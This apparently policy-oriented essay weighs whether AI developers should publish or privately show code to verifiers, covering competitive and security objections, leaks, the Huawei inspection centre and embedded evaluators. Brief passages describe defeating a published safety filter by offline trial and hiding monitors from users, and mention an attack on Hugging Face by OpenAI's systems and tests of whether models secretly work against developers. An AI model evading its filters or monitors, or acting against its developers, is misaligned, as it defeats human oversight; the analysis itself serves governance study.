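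An earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, gives more cause for suspicion. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR, which read both, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Learning that Anthropic was less sure than its public report suggested would probably not have helped a competitor train a better model. The competitive objection covers methods and some measurements, and a developer should have to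 give a separate argument for hiding anything else.

### DeepSeek's serving software

There have been few chances to see what happens when valuable code becomes public. One came in the last week of February 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a series of programs it used to train and run its models. It had already released the weights of its main models, but they were difficult to run cheaply.

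The difficulty came from the models' design. Each contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. An operator spreads the experts over many chips, which must constantly exchange data, and some experts get far more work than others. One of DeepSeek's programs handled the data exchange, another copied the busiest experts to even out the load, and others sped up the arithmetic. DeepSeek then described the whole serving system. It calculated that charging its top price for every request would have brought in $562,027 in a day, while renting the chips cost $87,072. Its actual income was much lower because it offered discounts and a free service.

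Competitors could and did copy nearly all of this. In May 2025 the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, reported that it had used several of the released components to come close to DeepSeek's published speeds on 96 Nvidia chips. The team put its cost at about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged customers. Any hosting company had access to an engineering advantage that DeepSeek had built for itself within about ten weeks.

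Nobody knows how much business DeepSeek lost by publishing some of its serving code. Other companies had been hosting its models since the weights came out, so the effect of the code can't be separated from the effect of the weights. DeepSeek also didn't publish the complete code and data for training its models, and it later explained that its full serving engine was too entangled with its internal systems to release whole. The case does show that published serving code spreads quickly, and that it immediately benefits competitors by making their operations cheaper rather than by giving them a better model.

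### The Claude Code leak

In the other case, Anthropic released the source code of Claude Code by accident. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Companies usually scramble the code of such programs before distributing them. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that let anyone recover the original code. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic called it "human error in release packaging, not a security breach".

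Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

The leaked code showed how Anthropic had built the agent. cloudmagazin (2026) lists the system through which the model uses tools, the detailed rules on what it may do without asking, and the layer that coordinates several agents. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leak also revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance, and gave competitors a detailed roadmap. VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property".

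If the leak hurt Anthropic, the harm is hard to see in its revenue. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts the company's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion by late May, two months after the leak. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, still described Claude Code as Anthropic's "moat", its protection against competitors, and credited it with 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this to models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI, and doesn't mention the leak.

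Revenue is an imprecise measure of the damage from the leak. Demand for AI was growing so fast that it could easily have hidden a real loss, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without the leak. Competitors may also have copied ideas without saying so. Still, the damage was probably small. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line coding agents in 2025, so the general design was already widely known. The leaked program was also of limited use without a strong model, and the leak included neither Claude's weights nor the code that trained them. The roadmap was probably the most valuable part, and a developer who published on purpose could leave out unreleased features.

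### What else a competitor would need

Sceptics of the competitive objection can reply that code is only part of a developer's advantage, and that the rest lies in chips, data, finished weights and staff. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing come to roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and a competitor with the training code would still have to pay for the training. It would also lack the engineers who remember what failed and why, and who can tell which lines of code matter.

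Secrets also leak in other ways. Researchers publish papers and change employers, taking what they know with them. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Sometimes a competitor works out the method itself. OpenAI released its first o1 model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding, along with a paper describing how it had trained R1. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the best models with public weights were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A developer that publishes loses only the lead it would otherwise have kept, which may be a matter of months.

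How much this reply proves depends on the competitor. A common simplification treats a developer's effective compute as its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms:

E = C × A.

Suppose a developer has four times a competitor's compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient, which gives it an eightfold advantage. If it publishes its algorithms, the competitor catches up on efficiency and the advantage falls to fourfold. Against a competitor with equal compute, the developer would lose its entire twofold advantage by publishing. The reply that a developer keeps its compute advantage is therefore convincing for small companies but weak for the other leading laboratories, which developers worry about most. It is weaker still for rival states with similar numbers of chips.

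The plan to have AI improve AI makes even a short lead more valuable. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace by October 2026. If each model helps to build the next, a developer that is four months ahead may be able to use those months to extend its lead. It is uncertain whether leads grow this way, because competitors have AI research assistants too. But a company that expects its lead to grow will value its training code at far more than the savings in the table.

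How much a developer loses by publishing therefore depends on which code the verifier needs. The reply works well for safety filters, the wrappers that prove a filter ran, and much of the software around an agent, because a competitor gains little from these without a good model. The developer loses more by publishing serving code, because competitors can use it to cut their own bills, though they can't learn from it how to train a model. Publishing the code that prepares training data also gives away part of the developer's data advantage, since competitors can see which sources the developer chose and what it threw out.

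The reply fails for training algorithm code, at least when the competitor is equally advanced. A verifier needs this code to check a rule about training methods. The developer could therefore prove that it filters its outputs by publishing code that gives competitors little advantage, but to prove by publishing code that it avoided a forbidden training method, it would have to give away its best research.

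A rule that made every developer publish would reduce the loss, because each would get the others' code in return. The leader would still lose the most, since it has the least to learn from the others. The rule would also have to apply to developers in every country. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that stricter regulation in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate faster, as Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause*. If only Western developers had to publish their training code, those competitors could read it and keep their own closed.

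## The security objection: who gains more from reading the code

A developer with no competitors might still refuse to publish its code, because criminals and hostile states would read it too. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), the law professor Peter Swire treats security and competition as largely independent questions, so the commercial value of code is a poor guide to whether it is safe to publish.

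The security objection combines three fears. Attackers might find flaws in the software and break into the systems that run it. Users might learn how a model's safeguards work and get around them. A hostile state or group might learn how to build a strong model of its own. These fears differ mainly in what the developer can do afterwards. It can repair a flaw once somebody finds it. It can also strengthen a safeguard, though users may soon get around the new version too, but it can't take back a training method that a hostile state has already learned.

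### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security specialists generally distrust secrecy as a defence. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, argued that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used". Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system.

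Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but warn that developers who rely on secrecy may feel safer than they are, and that they lose the help of outsiders who would have found flaws. They also cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

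An AI developer could follow Kerckhoffs by publishing its programs and keeping its passwords and signing keys secret. In practice, people sometimes leave secrets in the code they publish. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases*, reported in November that the security firm ControlPlane had found many leaked credentials in public government code, along with other vulnerabilities.

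### Anderson's symmetry result

Kerckhoffs's principle is that developers should build systems that would remain secure after publication, but it doesn't settle whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson worked out conditions under which it helps both equally. He first presented the result in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

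Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test sets off bug i with a small probability Eᵢ. After t tests, the chance that nobody has found this bug is about e^(−Eᵢt). If the developer fixes every bug as soon as a test reveals it, the program's remaining failure rate is

E = Σ Eᵢ · e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t.

K depends on the initial quality of the code. The rate falls slowly because testers find the obvious bugs early, and the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. The K/t form follows if the number of bugs with a failure rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε, since ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t. It also fits engineers' long-standing observation that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

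Now suppose the developer publishes the source code, and that reading it makes everyone λ times faster at finding bugs. In t hours, the defenders do as much testing as they would have done in λt hours without the code, so the failure rate per test falls to K/(λt). But attackers now also get through λ times as many tests per hour. The rate at which they find flaws is

λ · K/(λt) = K/t,

the same as before publication.

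Anderson cites an estimate that λ, the factor by which having the source speeds up finding flaws, is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If K = 1, finding the next flaw takes about as long as the testing already done. With the code closed to everyone, an attacker therefore needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw after defenders have tested for 10,000 hours. If the code is open and λ = 5, the same testing is equivalent to 50,000 hours without the source, and an attacker without the source would need about 50,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. But the attacker has the source too, works five times faster, and again needs about 10,000 hours.

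The calculation changes because a developer's own staff can read the code even when nobody else can. If staff did all 10,000 hours of testing with the source, an attacker without it would need 50,000 hours, and publication would cut that to 10,000. To bring it back to 50,000, outside defenders would have to add 40,000 hours of testing. In general, if testing without the source takes λ times as long, outside defenders have to add λ − 1 times as many hours as the staff did.

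Anderson replies that commercial software goes out to tens of thousands of outside testers, who also lack the source and soon do far more testing than the staff. That reply was more convincing when people had to do the testing. A large AI developer can now have its own models read its private code around the clock, and volunteers would struggle to do four times as much. For such a developer, secrecy probably gives some real protection against people looking for flaws. A small company that has barely tested its code would need much less outside help to benefit on balance from publishing it, provided somebody is interested enough to read it.

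### What breaks the tie

Anderson wanted the result to draw attention to how real software departs from the model. He never argued that open and closed systems are equally safe in practice.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Who gains from open code |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix bugs at once, and users install the fixes | IBM used to fix mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and many users put off updates | Attackers |
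| Bugs are independent | One new kind of attack can expose a whole family of flaws, which readers of the source can quickly look for | Whoever looks first |
| Everyone tests at random | Source code shows which parts are new, and new parts contain most of the bugs | Attackers, unless the developer checks those parts first |
| The code starts out equally good | Programmers may take more care if they expect strangers to read their work | Defenders |
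| Testers are equally effective | Users of open programs may report problems more often and more usefully | Defenders |
| There are enough bugs for averages to hold | In a small program, one lucky find can decide the outcome | Either side |

When a system has a great many bugs and each is very hard to find, attackers have the advantage whether or not the code is open. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of removing the one the attacker found.

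Some indirect evidence suggests that attackers and defenders both gain from disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on publicly announced flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. According to the researchers' summary for LSE, however, those attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. They think the attacks ended sooner because defenders put countermeasures in place faster. The study concerned announcements of known flaws, which help attackers much more directly than source code does.

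### Attackers who can try again

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire drew on military history to ask when soldiers are right that loose lips sink ships and when programmers are right that there is no security through obscurity. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first intruder but badly if intruders can return, learn from what happened and tell their friends. Attacks on software are usually of this second kind, because attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails and hackers share their discoveries. Swire noted that the US military's computers already came under attack more than 10,000 times a month.

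*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. In the military case, such as revealing where a minefield is, it helps attackers and does almost nothing for defenders, who have little to learn from outsiders about their own mines. Disclosure can also help both sides a lot, as when companies share warnings about threats, or make little difference to either because the information is already widely available.

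According to Swire, defenders gain most from open code when many separate parties use a system and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or order them all to install a fix. An open-source model-serving program used by hundreds of hosting companies fits this description. A single AI developer's private serving code fits it less well. Attackers can probe the service as often as they like, which favours openness, but the developer controls every copy and can fix them all without telling outsiders.

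### What AI has changed

AI makes it much easier for both maintainers and attackers to search source code for flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for open-source maintainers, states that language models now find flaws, write fixes and review code faster than any human team can. Most AI-generated reports of flaws were worthless at first, but their quality improved markedly a few months into 2026.

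Maintainers now complain that a dozen people may report the same flaw at about the same time. These duplicate reports suggest that defenders are better off than in Anderson's example of a million rare bugs. If everyone's tools tend to find the same flaws, a maintainer who runs them first will remove many of the flaws attackers would have found. The maintainer loses this advantage when attackers have a stronger model.

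Repairs have become the harder part. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create more review work for maintainers, while many projects have no reliable funding. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that large technology companies are also struggling, and that they say a flood of poorly researched AI reports makes real vulnerabilities harder to pick out.

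In an open project, even a published fix can help an attacker. Researchers traditionally keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now gives less protection, because AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses one source of such clues, fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to the version people use. Until the project adds the fix there too, anyone can read it to learn what is wrong with the released version. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find.

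The assumption that developers fix bugs at once has therefore become the most important one in Anderson's model. A developer that runs all its own servers can nearly satisfy it by installing a fix first and publishing the new code afterwards. But a verifier who compares the running program with the public code would then find a mismatch after each urgent fix until the new code is published, and the developer and verifier would need to agree on how long that may last.

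### Organisations that closed their code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet argues that anyone can now use AI to scan a public codebase systematically, so publishing code is like handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He also complains that each AI security product finds different flaws, which leaves the company unsure whether its code is safe. This is evidence against the hopeful reading of duplicate reports. FOSS Force (2026) notes that companies leaving open source usually still let people read the code under a stricter licence. Cal.com couldn't do this because it wanted to keep the code away from AI.

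Pumfleet's main example is a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in an open-source operating system. It's FOSS points out that the system's developers have since fixed the flaw, and objects that Cal.com treats AI only as a tool for attackers. It also notes that Cal.com had already rewritten important parts of its private version, including how users log in. So a verifier who read the public code would have checked a different program from the one that handled customers' data.

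NHS England, which runs England's health service, made a similar decision in May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes guidance that all NHS England code must be "private by default" from 11 May unless a board approves an exceptional need. Willison's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026) links the decision to flaws the NHS learned about through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to find vulnerabilities.

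Terence Eden wrote in *NHS goes to war against open source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026) that closing the code came too late, because others had already copied it, and that AI tools work just as well on closed software. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) added that attackers could still study the running systems, while independent experts could no longer find and report problems. Kimmich and John objected in *Open by Default After AI* (2026) that NHS England had published no account of the threat it had in mind, and that nobody had shown that attackers lost a meaningful advantage.

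The central government disagreed with the NHS too. Its guidance of 14 May, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, attributes most of the risk to weaknesses that organisations fail to fix quickly. It accepts that published code can modestly speed up an attacker's analysis, and that AI may increase the effect, but still recommends openness by default. The housing ministry recently opened the code of its system for managing data on housing for Ukrainians (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*), though the ministry's policy lets teams keep some code private for security. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that NHS England was still withdrawing code in November.

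The point about existing copies is strong for old code but weaker for new code, since a copy from May matches the program less closely each time its developers change it. None of these critics or defenders counts attacks before and after a project closed its code, so they rely more on reasoning than on measurement.

Whether AI is just as effective against closed software, as Eden claims, depends on where the software runs. If a company distributes a program, attackers have a compiled copy to study. AI can now rebuild readable source code from many such programs by compiling each attempt and comparing the result with the original. Keeping the source private therefore protects distributed software much less than it used to. If a program runs only on the company's own servers, attackers can send requests and study the replies, but they have no copy to take apart unless they break in. AI developers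 keep their training code and most of their serving code on their own servers, so that code is far less exposed than coding agents and other programs that run on customers' computers.

### Learning to defeat the safeguards

A filter that blocks dangerous requests is harder to defend once it is public. When users attack a filter on the developer's servers, the developer can see their attempts, learn from them and close their accounts. Users with a copy of the whole filter can try millions of phrasings on their own machines and send the developer only the one that works.

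In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this problem transferability, meaning that knowledge about a defence can help people attack it. Their example is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. When the researchers used a detector to remove the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

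However, a developer could publish a filter's code and keep its weights secret, much as Kerckhoffs would publish a cipher and keep the key secret. The code may only pass each request to a small model and block anything that scores above a limit, while the weights determine what the model recognises. The comparison with a cipher is imperfect because retraining a filter takes longer than changing a key, and attackers can gradually learn what the filter blocks from its refusals. The verifier could also tell from the code only that a filter ran, not how strict it was.

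Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can keep working through repeated attacks because intruders don't learn where it is. A filter that refuses a request is like the pit, since the user immediately learns that it exists. A monitor that quietly flags suspicious accounts for staff to review is more like the camera, and publishing its rules would reveal much more than publishing the filter's. A developer therefore has a better reason to hide its monitoring code than its filter code. If it has released the model's weights, there is no point hiding either to protect that model, because anyone who runs it can leave the safeguards out.

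### Harms without a patch

Anderson's λ cancels because defenders use the published code to remove flaws that attackers would otherwise find. A published training method gives defenders no flaws to fix, but a hostile state can use it to build a stronger model.

Shevlane and Dafoe made the general version of this argument after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that disclosure works well for software flaws because developers can often write a fix within weeks, and the fix removes the problem completely and spreads automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw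 by themselves.

Other fields don't share these advantages. Research on making a virus does little for defence if nobody can develop a vaccine. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand. A uranium centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to these cases because its misuse exploits human habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

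The harm from publication also depends on who can use the code. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest gains among those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A small criminal group couldn't do much with the training code for a leading model, because it couldn't afford the chips, and it would gain far more from finished weights. The code would be most useful to a state or company that has the chips but uses weaker methods. A state with equally good researchers would gain less, but Shevlane and Dafoe want developers to consider everyone who might misuse the research, not only a state like that. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest that developers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

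Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. Their framework deliberately leaves out the other benefits of openness, including one they mention, that it helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. A verifier wants the code for this purpose. If reading it allowed rival states to enforce a limit on dangerous training, the agreement might prevent more harm than the published methods caused. Their argument can't settle that comparison, but a developer that publishes takes on the risk immediately, while the benefit depends on an agreement that may fail.

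### Who could have no security concerns

The Oxford proposal for open code assumes that the prover has no security concerns about publishing its code. A developer has few such concerns about software it already distributes, such as a coding agent, because attackers can already study the compiled program. It also has few about a short wrapper that proves a filter ran, because it can test the wrapper thoroughly before release. In both cases, the developer would still have to remove passwords and keys from the code and be able to deliver fixes quickly.

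It is less clear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from published serving code. A developer that runs its own servers, searches the code with strong AI models and repairs flaws within hours would take a small risk by publishing. The risk would be larger for a developer that depends on customers to install updates, although a widely used open program may attract enough outside testing to offset it.

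For training code, the developer's position relative to others matters more than the quality of its security team. A university or a company well behind the leaders adds little danger by publishing methods that capable states already know, but a leading developer would add more, even if it has no commercial rivals and its code contains no flaws. This is true even if one rival state has already stolen the code, because publication would also give it to every state that hasn't. An agreement on dangerous training methods would mainly concern leading developers, so the Oxford assumption is least likely to hold for the code that the agreement's verifiers would most need to read.

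## Showing the code to an inspector only

A developer that won't publish its code may still agree to a private inspection. The verifier reads the code, but competitors don't learn the training methods and criminals can't search the code for flaws. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this argument about the company's safety work in general. Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

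Inspectors who work inside a company can also see more than those who only test its finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught an incident like this year's attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. But external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

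### Automated checks and human judgement

Harack and colleagues describe a range of ways to inspect secret material. At one end, a program examines the code on a protected machine and reports only the result. At the other, human assessors explore the material largely as they choose. Human assessors give the verifier more reason to trust the inspection, because an experienced reader may notice a function that has no obvious purpose, while a fixed test finds only what its author thought to look for. However, the prover has more reason to trust a program, because people can remember secrets and pass them on.

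The two sides could combine these methods by running automated checks routinely and calling in people when a check finds something odd or the verifier challenges a particular file. People could fill in while the automated tests are still immature. Harack and colleagues also suggest giving assessors the most sensitive material early in their term and less sensitive work later, so that they have useful work while their travel is still restricted.

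Harack and colleagues doubt that a person could add much to what the tools find in a huge set of training data or a large model, but they are more hopeful about small objects that a person can understand. Algorithm code is fairly small, so it is one of the better things to show a human inspector. It is also one of the easiest to leak, because an engineer who has read a new training method may be able to explain it in a few sentences, whereas nobody can memorise billions of weights.

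A developer that admits an inspector has to worry about the inspector's security as well as its own, because inspectors can leak secrets without meaning to. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames for it. METR (2026) also disclosed two attacks on its systems this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

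The inspector may also need to keep its tests secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access pay too little attention to the evaluator's privacy. A developer that sees the tests in advance can prepare for them, so an inspector who works on the developer's computers may reveal the tests and make the inspection less useful.

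### The Huawei centre

The best-documented trial of private code inspection took place in Britain. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, supplied much of the country's phone and broadband network, and the government wanted to know whether this was safe. In 2010 the two sides agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, where British staff could examine the company's source code. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), the centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei.

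Huawei therefore paid the people who inspected its code. Two safeguards were meant to keep them independent. The staff had to hold Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance, and from 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, chaired the Board, which also included people from other parts of government, Huawei and the phone companies. The Board published a report each year, which gave outsiders an assessment of code they couldn't read.

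The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had done its job and that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". But the Board's *2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

One reason was that the inspectors couldn't show that the code they had read was the code in the network. The NCSC wanted the centre to build each program from the source code it held and compare the result with the program that British phone companies had installed, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. This requires a reproducible build, but the Board said Huawei couldn't "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*.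 A mismatch might be harmless or might mean that Huawei had installed something else, and the inspectors had no easy way to tell which. Even with the source code, a laboratory and years to work, they couldn't complete this step unless Huawei improved its engineering.

The other problems concerned the quality of the code. Huawei had poor control over software it took from other suppliers, including software that security depended on. The Board's 2019 report described one base-station product that contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have meant finding and updating every copy. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Board found further significant problems that year but didn't blame them on interference by the Chinese state.

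Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* records that by 2020 the NCSC found the centre more capable than before, and that the accountants Ernst & Young had no major concerns about its independence from Huawei's headquarters. The Board still offered only limited assurance. Converge Digest reports that the Board discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its promised reforms.

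The centre's staff succeeded in finding serious faults in the code of Huawei's products, and the Board made the general findings public. This is good evidence that Huawei's ownership of the centre didn't silence the staff. But the inspections couldn't settle whether Britain should trust Huawei. In July 2020 the government banned Huawei from the country's 5G networks and required all its 5G equipment to be removed by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips, which would have forced the company to redesign its products with parts that the NCSC didn't think it could vouch for.

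Some people suspected the inspectors instead. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post, asked why the staff needed such high clearance to read code that probably wasn't very secret, and whether the real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could use for spying. The post offers no evidence for this, but a prover can't easily rule it out, because an inspector can keep quiet about a flaw and GCHQ is the NCSC's parent organisation.

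Microsoft has run a larger but less revealing programme since 2003. Its Government Security Program lets officials from dozens of countries read source code under confidentiality, including at the company's transparency centres. Russia and China both joined in the first year, so even governments that distrust one another can accept the same arrangement. But each government draws its own conclusions and no board publishes an annual assessment, so a country outside the programme learns little except that others were allowed to inspect the code.

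### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began to admit inspectors on similar terms in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it called employee-like access. They received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence.

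"Employee-like" access may not include all of the source code, since a company that guards its training methods has good reason to keep them from many of its own staff. To rely on METR's account of the training code, a verifier would need to know which files METR's staff could open and whether they could check that those files had produced the model.

OpenAI went further on paper. In November it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists source code among the internal resources that assessors may receive, along with model checkpoints, training data and discussions with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the condition attached to this list, that access depends on "what each evaluation needs". The agreed projects are narrower:

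| Assessor at OpenAI | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Would a model secretly work against its developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| METR | Did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)? | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records from that run |
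| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains? | The model's internal workings |

None of these descriptions mentions source code. The assessors could ask for it, and Apollo might need some of it to judge whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour. But the assessments are mostly studies of how models behave and whether the company would notice a problem. An assessor could complete one very well without knowing whether OpenAI had used a forbidden training method.

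All four can publish, with restrictions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and can explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

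Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most open about its limits. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore know more than the public, but a rival government has no more reason to trust the committee than to trust OpenAI.

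Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff helps inspectors learn what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

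Inspectors who receive only a few selected files may not know that another file changes what those files do. An employee could save them weeks by mentioning it informally, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone at the company who isn't approved.

### When the law can demand code

All these AI arrangements are voluntary, so the companies can narrow them or let them lapse. A regulator with legal powers is in a stronger position. The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on source code, each with different conditions.

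Article 74 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A national authority can see the source code if it gives reasons and meets two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system follows the Act's requirements, and it must already have exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed those requirements to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery, so an authority has little to check the code against until then.

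Article 92 matters more for the developers of leading models. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU. The Commission can request access to the model "including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both articles impose a duty of confidentiality that specifically protects source code and trade secrets, so the Commission can't publish the code for others to check.

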